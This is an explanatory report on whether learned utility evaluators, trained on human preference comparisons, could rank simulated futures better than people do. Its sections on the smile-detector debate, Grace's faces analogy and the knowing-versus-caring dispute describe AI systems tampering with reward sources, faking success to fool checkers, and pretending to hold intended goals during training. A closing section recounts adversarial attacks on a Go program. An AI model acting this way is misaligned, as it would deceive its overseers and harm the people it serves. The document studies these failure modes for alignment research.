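# Could a learned evaluator judge simulated futures by human utility better than people do?

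## What a learned utility evaluator is and what counts as judging better than a person

A learned utility evaluator is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a description of an outcome and estimates its utility, a number representing how good the outcome is for a person or a group. Developers fit the function to records of human judgement, most often choices between two outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. They then apply it to outcomes that nobody has compared.

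A learned utility evaluator is a trained model that ranks predicted futures by how good they are for people. Machines already outperform people at several kinds of pattern recognition, so such an evaluator might also rank futures more accurately than people do. Evidence can bear on this only once someone has specified what the evaluator is estimating and which people it must outperform.

### World model, evaluator, planner

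The evaluator judges futures simulated by a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what would follow from an action. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and test actions in them before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. It defines one, roughly, as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, built with limited computing power. For this report, a world model only has to produce simulated futures, which may take the form of text, video or a sequence of internal numbers.

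A planner then uses the scores to choose among the actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual loop. The world model simulates several candidate courses of action from the current state, and a reward predictor and a value function score each simulated run. The agent carries out the selected action, and the process repeats.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) uses a language model to evaluate predicted outcomes. The model is given the goal, the history so far and the predicted result of each candidate action, and is asked to assign each candidate a cost between 0 and 100. The prompt also describes the predictions as "uncertain suggestions, not facts". The cost measures progress towards a goal that has already been set. A utility evaluator has the harder job of estimating how good each predicted outcome would be for people.

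Take a toy case. Marta is forty, her firm has offered her a promotion in another city, and her father has fallen ill. The world model describes three futures, and an evaluator fitted to people's choices scores them:

- she takes the promotion and moves: 1.8
- she stays in her present job, near her friends: 0.8
- she takes a year's leave to look after her father: 0.3

The planner picks the promotion. Suppose Marta follows the advice and the year goes badly. If the job was nothing like what the world model predicted, the world model failed. If everything happened as predicted and the year was still bad for her, the evaluator failed. It's also possible that the planner failed by never considering asking the firm to wait six months. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and argues that people who conflate the two can't tell where a failure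 came from. The same applies to successes. Better video prediction, for instance, is progress in world models, but it is very little evidence that anything can score the videos.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Few people could say that a future is worth 1.8. Most can say which of two futures they would rather have, so developers collect comparisons and work back to scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

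P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

U(A) and U(B) are the scores of the two outcomes, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1, as between Marta's promotion and her present job, gives 73%, and a gap of 1.5, as between the promotion and the year of leave, gives 82%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

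Training uses the same formula to infer scores from people's choices. The evaluator scores both outcomes in a pair, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The training procedure then penalises the evaluator by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome the person chose. If it gave the promotion 73% and the person chose the promotion, the penalty is 0.31; if the person chose the other job, it is 1.31. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs. Unlike a table of scores, which would work just as well for three futures, the network can also score a fourth that resembles them in some ways and not in others.

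The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A positive score therefore means only that a future ranks above those with lower scores, not that it is good.

The historical example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that showed better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a network to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained the agent to behave in ways the network scored highly. An evaluator fitted to human comparisons and then used to train or steer another AI system is called a reward model. Across eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.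 About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

So the method works, at least where a person can recognise good behaviour in two seconds. Nobody can judge that quickly whether a year in another city is good for Marta. Later work has also refined the input. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits reward models to graded answers that record how strongly someone prefers one option, and tests how the models handle answers from annotators who misjudge that strength by a step and from annotators who answer at random.

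### Good in what sense?

The formula does not specify which question people were answering, so the same procedure yields a different evaluator if they answer a different question.

An evaluator could aim at what a person chooses, at how they later fare and feel, or at what they would endorse on reflection, meaning what they would judge good if informed and given time to think. If Marta chose today, she would take the promotion. If a researcher called her every evening for the next few years and asked how she felt, she would report her best evenings if she stayed near her friends. If she had a month to think, with a full picture of all three futures, she would say that the year with her father was the right one, although she would neither pick it now nor enjoy it much. Evaluators built for each of these targets would therefore recommend different futures to Marta, even if all of them were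 perfectly accurate.

Cases like this are fairly ordinary. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He adds that wanting and liking depend on distinct brain processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. A utility function inferred from choices ignores these internal processes and captures only the wanting. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, note a milder case from economics, where people may say relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one.

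Some developers have moved away from choice as the target. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, asked people which videos were more pleasant to watch and fitted a scoring model to rankings of about 26,000 videos. They did this because content that provokes envy or anger holds attention very well, so a recommender system can maximise engagement while its users are unhappy. But their target is a feeling in the moment, which is still different from how well a person's life goes. Reflective endorsement is the hardest of the three to collect data on, because people seldom get the conditions needed to make that judgement.

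### Better than whom?

"Better than humans" is equally vague, because it doesn't specify which humans. The evaluator could be compared with Marta herself, who knows things about her life that no description contains, or with her sister or an old friend. It could also be compared with a stranger who reads the same three paragraphs it does, or with the combined votes of a panel of strangers. Beating the stranger is a much smaller achievement than beating Marta, and it is also the easiest for researchers to test.

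Abdel Haq and colleagues provide a good example because they specify both the target and the rival. They gave Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Choices made by GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, predicted a respondent's choice better than another respondent's choice did. The target is therefore a stated choice, and the rival is a stranger who was answering for himself and wasn't trying to predict anyone else's choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues say it would be wrong to conclude that language models know our preferences better than we do.

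A panel is harder to beat than one stranger because individual errors tend to cancel out in a vote. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, uses panels of five and reports that a single designer matches the panel's verdict about 74% of the time. A model that matches it 80% of the time doesn't necessarily have better taste than a designer, because the panel's taste is still the standard and the model may only be guessing the majority more reliably on pairs where the panel split.

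*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that anyone who treats human labels as the truth has already assumed that no model trained on them can be better than the humans. It instead judges both against an oracle, an unobserved source of right answers, and infers from patterns of agreement how close each comes. Under its assumptions, several language models of the time were very probably superhuman at the tasks it examined. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), on natural-language understanding, examined how such comparisons were set up and found no real evidence for superhuman performance, and no proper basis for claiming the opposite either. If people can't settle whether models are superhuman at reading comprehension, they should be slow to claim that models are superhuman at judging human welfare, where the right answers would depend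 on how good a life is.

### Pairwise accuracy and the noise ceiling

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of outcomes that a judge puts in the right order. Random guessing scores 50%. If the right order is defined as the one the person gave, the highest achievable score is below 100%, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again.

Suppose people repeat their answer to a two-way question 80% of the time. Assume that each person has a fixed preference, and that each answer matches it with probability p, independently of the other answer. Two answers agree when both match the preference or both miss it, so

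p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives p ≈ 0.89. A predictor that knew the preference perfectly would agree with any single answer 89% of the time and could not do better. That figure is the noise ceiling.

Marta's own earlier answer, used as a prediction, scores only 80% rather than 89% because it is noisy too. A model at 85% would therefore predict Marta better than her earlier answer does, because it is steadier and not because it knows anything about her that she doesn't. Any claim that a machine has overtaken people's own consistency may reflect only this difference in noise.

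Real figures are similar to those in the worked example. In the life-story survey, people who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time, which puts the ceiling at about 85%. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.5% agreement between people's answers two weeks apart on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Many of those questions offer more than two answers, so the formula doesn't carry over directly.

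In *TripScore* (2025), travel specialists compared pairs of itineraries and could choose either one or reject both. Any two specialists agreed 71.7% of the time. If their errors fall evenly on the two wrong options, the ceiling for an evaluator's agreement with them is about 84%. The automatic evaluator agreed with the specialists on 60% of pairs, which looks less poor against 84% than against 100%. Under the same assumptions, all three specialists on a pair should agree 59.4% of the time. They agreed 59.0% of the time, which is some evidence that the assumptions are reasonable.

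No predictor can be expected to correlate with the data more strongly than the square root of the data's reliability. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) states this rule for a different problem, forecasting which tasks an AI system will improve on, and notes that neuroscientists use the same construction.

The 89% ceiling is itself somewhat high, because it assumes that every question is equally noisy. If people always repeat their answers on half the questions and do so only 60% of the time on the rest, the average is still 80%, but the ceiling drops to 86%. Repeated errors are a worse problem. Someone who misreads a question the same way both times appears perfectly consistent, which raises the ceiling, and a model gets credit for predicting the misreading.

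A score above the ceiling usually indicates a problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) has a fixed rule of treating such a score as a sign that test answers leaked into training, that the ceiling was too low, or that the procedures didn't match, and never as superhuman performance.

### What the evidence has to answer

Can a model predict the human judgement? Fresh comparisons that the model has not seen, scored against the noise ceiling, can answer that.

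Testing whether the judgement tracks what is good for people requires a second measurement, such as how people fared afterwards or what they said once they knew more. Adding any number of comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

Another test is whether the evaluator stays reliable when a planner searches for futures that score highly. A planner that looks through a million futures instead of three will tend to find the ones the evaluator overrates, and past some point a higher score can go with a worse outcome (overoptimisation). This could happen even while the evaluator's average accuracy on ordinary pairs looks excellent. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that they needed to keep collecting human answers during training to stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

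*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) has about the cleanest design for testing this, on tasks where a planner must reach a goal specified by an image. For each set of 64 candidate action sequences, it executes every sequence from the same starting state and compares the true cost of the one the planner ranked best with the lowest true cost in the set. This requires returning to the starting state for each sequence. Marta's choice can't be tested this way, because she will live only one of her three futures and nobody will observe the other two.

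## The argument from pattern recognition, from smile detectors to generated faces

Since nobody will observe the futures that Marta turns down, much of the case for a learned evaluator rests on analogy. Machines have learned to recognise other complicated things, so perhaps they could learn to recognise a good future. People made this argument well before machines could recognise things reliably, and objections followed soon after.

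### The smile detector

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a column called *Super-Intelligent Machines* in a computer graphics journal. He wanted intelligent machines to have an inborn love of people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, rewarding them for human happiness and penalising them for unhappiness. Hibbard argued that, since investors already used learning machines to predict securities prices, a machine could also learn to predict future human happiness and use those predictions as its values. That last step is a utility evaluator applied to a world model's output, with experienced well-being as the target.

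In a book chapter on AI risk that he circulated in draft in 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, singled out the column. He asked whether the trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network for its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, since they are presumably much easier to make than happy people.

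Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of happiness more accurate than any current human, and that molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page from the same year, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

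That would be a good reply if the AI could use its general intelligence to overrule its recogniser. Yudkowsky (2006), answering on the same lists, said that it couldn't: "The AI *is* the code." If the learned function gives a molecular smiley a high score, the AI has no other standard for rejecting that score, even though it might correctly classify the thing as a cluster of atoms and not a person. The trainers wouldn't have corrected the function in time either, because a weak AI can't make molecular smileys, so they never get to label one as "not a smile". Once the AI can make them, a galaxy of smileys would score high enough to outweigh the trainers' frowns.

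Yudkowsky expanded on this in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which rests partly on a counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" labels every possible image yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each newly labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. A million labels therefore subtract only a million from the exponent 2^65,536, leaving an enormous number of concepts that fit the data equally well, including some that count molecular smileys as smiles. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some concepts over others that fit the same examples, determines which one it learns.

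He illustrates the problem with a story about the US Army that he says he could never trace to a source. Researchers train a network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies 100 fresh photos perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it, it does no better than chance. All the tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and all the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Testing on the fresh photos didn't reveal this because they followed the same pattern. This kind of failure comes from distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it must judge.

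The counting argument shows that examples alone never determine a concept, but it doesn't show whether the biases of actual networks match the distinctions people care about. Nobody could have answered that by arithmetic in 2008. The argument applies as much to happiness as to cats, tanks and handwriting, which networks have learned to recognise. The same essay mocks the idea of training a network to play chess on winning and losing sequences of moves. That criticism has been much less convincing since AlphaGo, although systems of that kind also relied on search and self-play.

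Two of the essay's arguments still hold. The first is that some cases raise considerations nobody needed before. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was disputed publicly for years. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a learner decide whether withdrawing it counted as killing her, since nobody there was on life support and no Greek label could reflect what people now think about it. Simulated futures are likely to contain many such cases, and a better recogniser wouldn't obviously help with them, because the labels lack the necessary information.

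Even a perfect smile detector would be the wrong thing to build. Suppose the machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. It behaves well as long as pleasing people is its only way of producing smiles. When it becomes powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Hibbard's concession and his second design

Hibbard had already changed the design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what counted as human happiness, guided by agreement from the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem without solving it, since a machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

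In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later conceded a different problem, that a machine with his values would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. By then his stated target was "long-term life satisfaction". He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had described how a learning agent might tamper with the source of its rewards, and he declared the dispute about smiley faces moot.

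The question may not matter for the 2001 design, which fails either way, but the two failures have different causes. Giving a molecular smiley a high score is a recognition error, which better recognition would remove. People altered to be easily satisfied really are satisfied, so a flawless detector of life satisfaction would correctly give them a high score. Hibbard continued to claim that machine recognition could exceed human accuracy, but he stopped believing that this would be enough.

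His next design, in the book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first released in 2014), has simulated people do the judging. He starts by claiming that people can't write down their own values. In one experiment he describes, men chose between photos of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the photo they had turned down. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. He then argues from pattern recognition again, this time using translation. Rules written by expert linguists never translated very accurately, and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better, so he reasons that statistical learning may also do better with values.

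The design has two stages. An agent that takes no actions watches people for a long period and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person. A separate agent then acts, and it scores possible futures by putting them to the modelled people, who each answer with a number between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so the score is an average over the answers a person might give:

u(future) = Σ P(answer) × answer / Σ P(answer)

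The denominator accounts for the chance that a modelled person doesn't answer within the time limit. Suppose modelled Marta gives a future 0.9 with probability 0.4, gives it 0.5 with probability 0.4, and otherwise doesn't answer. Her score is (0.36 + 0.20) / 0.8 = 0.7. The agent then averages everyone's scores. If her father's score is 0.2 and her sister's is 0.6, the average for the three is 0.5. Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's numbers, and defends the 0-to-1 limit as something like one person, one vote. He also considers replacing the average with the lowest score, after John Rawls's theory of justice, which here would be the father's 0.2.

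In the simplest version, the agent asks people's simulated future selves about their recent experience. This brings back the problem Hibbard had just conceded, because the agent can raise the score by altering those future selves. So he has the agent ask a model of the person as she is now. The model of present-day Marta explores the simulated future through an interactive display and then scores it. Changing future Marta's tastes no longer helps, because she doesn't do the scoring.

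This does block that route, at least if the model is accurate. It also means that the evaluator can judge a short stretch of a future no better than Marta can, because an accurate model of her will repeat any mistake she would make after looking around it. The gain is mostly in quantity, since the agent can show far more futures to a modelled Marta than anyone could show to the real one. Averaging over many people also removes some of the inconsistency in their answers.

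### Faces with noses

By 2022 networks were producing pictures of nonexistent people that hardly anyone could tell from real photographs. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used these images to reopen the argument, challenging Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving one component out of a utility function can ruin the whole. If the function omits boredom, for instance, the future it rates best might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

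Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is nothing like a face, yet networks trained on faces generate them with noses. She showed eight images from the website This Person Does Not Exist, without picking the best ones, and reported that almost none of the site's faces were visibly abnormal, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory leaves out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory leaves off the nose. A network that learns from many examples tends instead to make small errors spread over the whole pattern, and it isn't clear that small errors in values would be a disaster. People's values also differ, and people seem to learn them partly from examples. Grace thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

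She writes *d* for the distance between the goals people wanted an AI to have and the goals it ends up with, and says that more data makes it smaller. One single number may hide the important part, though. Two utility functions could agree to within 0.01 on a million futures and disagree wildly about one more, and on average they would still be almost identical. A stricter measure asks what happens when each function gets its way:

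d = U(the best future according to U) − U(the best future according to the learned function)

If the learned function's favourite is the one future it badly overrates, this *d* is enormous. It would probably also be large between any two people, so either most people should dread a future designed entirely by a well-meaning neighbour, or the measure is stricter than safety requires. Grace's argument that human values occupy a region rather than a single point supports the second reading.

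The debate under her essay turned the analogy into a comparison of two functions. One turns random noise into realistic faces. The other turns predicted states of the world into utility scores like those a person would give. Networks have learned the face function, so they can probably learn the utility function. Spelled out with the steps it needs in order to support a usable evaluator, the argument runs:

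1. Networks learn what human faces look like from examples, without leaving out anything important.
2. Networks can learn in the same way to give predicted futures the scores that people would give them.
3. The scores people would give track what is good for people.
4. The learned scores stay accurate on the futures that a planner picks out.
5. The AI system acts on the learned scores and not on something else.

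Together these would give a system that picks futures that are good for people. Grace argues mainly for the claim about faces and, by analogy, for the claim about learning human scores. She also says the last step could fail if training accidentally produces a system that has quite different goals and pretends to have the intended ones. Most of the replies were objections to the steps in between.

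### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

The faces on the website came from a generative adversarial network, which has two parts that train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. After training, the generator produces typical faces. If you set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, you get an image of an ordinary person.

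A planner searches for the future with the highest score, rather than a typical one. The equivalent for faces would be to search all possible images for the one that the discriminator rates as most face-like. Grace's critics expected the result to look nothing like a human being, and searches of this kind on image classifiers have produced some very strange pictures. Similarly, the most probable essay, according to a model of essays, may be one word repeated over and over, and knowing what essays are usually like doesn't tell you which one is best.

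Rare errors also matter more in planning than in generating faces. If one generated face in a million is green goo, nobody minds, and the developers can fix it. A planner that examines a million futures at the same error rate has about a 63% chance of encountering at least one bad mistake. If that mistake gives a terrible future an excellent score, the planner will choose that future.

Defenders of the analogy answered that planners don't have to work this way. Newer image generators, called diffusion models, combine a model of what images are like with a second model that says how well an image fits a request, and they sample images that are both plausible and fitting. A planner could do the same with futures and sample from the plausible ones in proportion to how good they seem:

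P(choose a future) ∝ P(future) × score^k

The value of k sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose 90% of the years a world model generates for Marta are ordinary and score 0.2, and 10% are good and score 0.9. One in a million is terrible but looks good enough to score 0.99. A planner that maximises the score chooses the terrible year. With k = 1, the sampling planner chooses it about four times in a million, but gives Marta an ordinary year two times out of three. With k = 10, she nearly always gets a good year, and the planner chooses the terrible one about once in 40,000 times. With k = 100, it chooses the terrible year one time in eight, and with k = 200, almost always.

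The counter-reply is therefore partly right. A middle setting can give the planner most of the benefit and little of the risk. But this depends on terrible, overrated futures being rare in the world model's output, and on somebody choosing k sensibly without knowing how rare they are. The critics also complained that this method stays safe by staying close to what is typical. A face generator loses little by doing so, because faces are common in photographs. But they predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces, or none at all, when asked for one. Many very good futures might be just as unlike anything in the training data.

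The defenders proposed improving the evaluator and the world model together. They would retrain the world model on its own simulated futures so that new things gradually become familiar to it. They pointed out that people can plan for strange futures. Developers of image generators had also found that they could greatly improve the generator while keeping the same evaluator. That is encouraging about plausibility, but retraining the evaluator requires someone who can provide new labels for the strange futures.

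A more basic defence was that an AI system with learned values may not search for the extreme points of its own evaluator, just as a person looking for a good relationship isn't looking for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of one. An image designed to excite a human brain's face detectors as strongly as possible might look monstrous too. So if a learned evaluator goes wrong when a planner searches a million futures for the one the evaluator rates highest, a fair comparison should test whether a person would do better with the same million.

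### Who can tell a good world from a bad one?

People recognise faces almost perfectly. If a generated face is wrong, anyone can see it, and developers can keep training until nobody does. People are much worse at recognising good worlds. If an AI is guarding a diamond and a person checks on it through a camera, the picture looks the same whether the diamond is there or someone has stuck a photograph of it in front of the lens. Training a network on the checker's verdicts rewards it for predicting whether the diamond looks safe to the checker, because that is what the labels record. If a task is hard enough, an AI may be able to fake success more easily than achieve it.

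The training data also differ. A face generator learns from photographs of actual faces, and nobody has to judge whether they are faces. No comparable collection of good futures exists. For Marta's three futures there are only people's opinions, including hers, so the utility function learns from those opinions.

People are much worse at judging futures than at judging faces, which leaves machines much more room to improve on them. But it also weakens the analogy where it would have to be strongest to show that machines could do *better* than people, because a network trained on human labels learns from the same weak judges. It can average away their random errors, as a panel vote does, but it will learn the errors that most people share as part of what is good. The theory of preference learning states this problem more exactly.

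The defenders' best reply is that Grace never needed a perfect judge. She claimed that learned models don't drop whole components, and a model trained on millions of human judgements probably wouldn't leave out boredom. This seems right, and it improves on the position in 2008. A narrower worry remains, that a future could seem to have every component when one of them is fake.

### Knowing and caring

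Many of Yudkowsky's allies thought the discussion missed the point. They expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to learn what people value, just as it would learn chemistry, and thought the difficulty was making it act on what it learned. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), summed up this view in the title of a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On this view, an AI clever enough to work out how to be safe would still need safety as a goal, and its programmers would have to give it that goal before it became too powerful to correct.

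Matthew Barnett disputed this history in 2023. By then, language models such as GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions about as sensibly as most people. Barnett argued that developers therefore had a function they could query that reflects human judgements about outcomes, and that earlier writers had expected such a function to be very hard to get. He claimed that *specifying* human values had turned out easier than those writers predicted, and that they should have become somewhat more optimistic. He didn't claim that they had expected AI to stay ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about anyone.

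They replied that they had always been talking about what an AI prefers, not what it can predict. *Magical Categories* gives some support to both sides. It says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good" that no set of examples fully covers. A model that gets those boundaries mostly right is evidence against that claim. But the permanent smiles in the same essay come from a machine that has learned its category perfectly, so the essay was never only about learning.

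The usual explanation for why preferences are harder to instil than knowledge is that the world corrects false beliefs. A system that is wrong about chemistry makes bad predictions, and fixing its reasoning there tends to improve its reasoning elsewhere. Nothing comparable corrects a system that predicts well but wants the wrong things. An AI that really wanted to calculate digits of pi, and believed that pleasing its trainers was the best way to be allowed to, would score the same in training as one that wanted to please them. Learning half of human values also doesn't lead a system to learn the other half.

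The reply is that training corrects whatever the trainers score. If half the examples test whether a system does the right thing, training penalizes those mistakes as much as mistakes about chemistry. Feedback also gets finer as the system learns. Once a system has learned not to lie, trainers will mark it down for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding. This is a fair description of training, but it doesn't address the pi calculator, which gets perfect marks. Trainers also can't mark down an AI for destroying the world, because they wouldn't survive to do it.

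An evaluator that only supplies scores to a planner needs no goals of its own, so whether it cares about people matters less than this debate suggests. But a model may contain accurate knowledge of what is good for people and still report a score that measures something else. For example, the score may measure what people approve of, which includes flattery, bribes and convincing lies. Developers would need it to reflect the judgement people would make if they knew the facts and had time to think, but training labels rarely contain that judgement.

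### Which premises are empirical

Anyone can test the claim about faces by counting how many of the generated faces are green. Researchers can also directly measure whether networks can learn to score futures as people would, so generated faces are only weak evidence on that question.

The claim that people's scores track what is good for people is partly conceptual, because someone has to decide which sense of "good" is meant, and no experiment can settle that. Once that is decided, whether the scores track it is a question for psychology.

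The claim that scores stay accurate under a planner's search also mixes logical and empirical questions. Logically, a function can be right about nearly every future and wrong about the one it scores highest, as the toy example of Marta's terrible year shows. How often this happens with a particular evaluator and planner has to be measured. Knowing what people value is also different by definition from pursuing it. In a system with a separate planner, the designers decide whether the system acts on the scores when they connect the planner to the evaluator. In a single trained agent, this is an open empirical question that is hard to settle, because an agent that only pretends to care about what people value can pass all the same tests as one that does care.

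## Face matching, Go and forecasting: where machines already judge better than people

Machines judge some things better than people do. How much that supports the case for a learned utility evaluator depends on where those machines got their correct answers, because a network that learns only from people's verdicts can't correct the errors that people share.

### Twenty pairs of faces

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of photographs. The task was to judge whether each pair showed the same person, and 12 did.

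The 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces for court cases, had three months and their usual tools. The 30 facial reviewers make quicker comparisons that give the police leads. The 13 super-recognisers had no formal training but were exceptionally good at recognising faces. Fingerprint examiners and students served as controls.

People rated each pair of photographs on a seven-point scale, from strong support for "different people" to strong support for "same person", and each algorithm gave each pair a similarity score. The researchers measured pairwise accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a judge rated a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair, with ties counting as half.

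| Judge | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm, 2017 | 0.96 |
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| Another algorithm, 2017 | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Algorithm, 2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm, 2015 | 0.68 |

The algorithms improved from a typical student's level to a typical examiner's in two years. The best algorithm's lead is small, though, and 35% of the examiners beat it. Comparing each of the 12 same-person pairs with each of the eight different-person pairs gives 96 comparisons, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.93 is about three comparisons. The researchers had also picked pairs that people and older algorithms tended to get wrong, which may have favoured newer algorithms that make different mistakes.

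Examiners and the best algorithm seem to make different mistakes. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's scores, the median AUC rose to 1.0, higher than for two examiners together.

In *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, a University of Notre Dame news item from July 2026, the researcher Ahmed Abbasi summarises the field by saying that the best systems now equal the best human experts. His own study compared how algorithms and 4,000 people judged the similarity of faces, and found that people who are good at recognising faces agree with the algorithms more often. Abbasi adds that if AI is the benchmark for good recognition, many people aren't very good at it. The algorithms' similarity judgments are a risky benchmark for recognition, because two strangers can look very alike and the algorithms often disagree with one another. They are also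 less accurate on races that their training data under-represents.

Facial identity doesn't have this problem. Phillips and colleagues took their pairs from photographs of 507 known people, so they could score both human and machine judges without asking anyone's opinion of the faces.

### How a Go program learns to score a position

Go is the clearest case of a machine that judges simulated futures better than people do. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, so no program can play out every continuation. A program needs a value network to estimate who will win from an unfinished position.

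AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to do this from finished games:

1. The program plays a game against itself to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
2. The training procedure takes a position from the game and labels it +1 if the player about to move went on to win, and −1 if that player lost.
3. The value network estimates the label from the position alone.
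4. The procedure adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the label.

AlphaGo's value network learned from about 30 million positions, each from a different game and labelled with that game's result, so no person had to judge whether a position was good. A single label can be misleading, since a player may win from a bad position because the opponent blunders. But if players win 70% of the games that pass through a certain kind of position, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

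The program then uses the value network to search a tree of possible continuations before each move. The search favours moves that have scored well so far, and moves that a second network, the policy network, rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the program updates the average score of every move that led there. After thousands of these passes, called visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

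Suppose the value network gives one move a 62% chance of winning and another 55%. The program looks further into the first move and finds two strong replies that would cut the chance to 40% and 38%. The average of the three estimates for the first move is now 47%, so the program switches to exploring the second. Search can correct the evaluator's mistakes because positions further down the tree are closer to the end of the game and usually easier to score. At the end, the rules determine the score.

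AlphaGo's policy network first learned by imitating human experts. In 2017, AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself, and it mastered chess and shogi as well as Go. In 2019, MuZero replaced the rules in its search with a learned model of what would follow from each move. It therefore had a learned world model, a learned evaluator and a planner, but its training still relied on results from real games played under the real rules.

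While developing these systems, DeepMind trained one network to predict human experts' moves and another of the same design to learn from the results of games against itself. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second played much better Go. A utility evaluator that learns from people's choices resembles the first network. It could become excellent at predicting their choices without choosing any better than they do.

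### The ring of stones

Superhuman evaluators have made errors that an opponent could exploit, even when they were trained on true results. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies.

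The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

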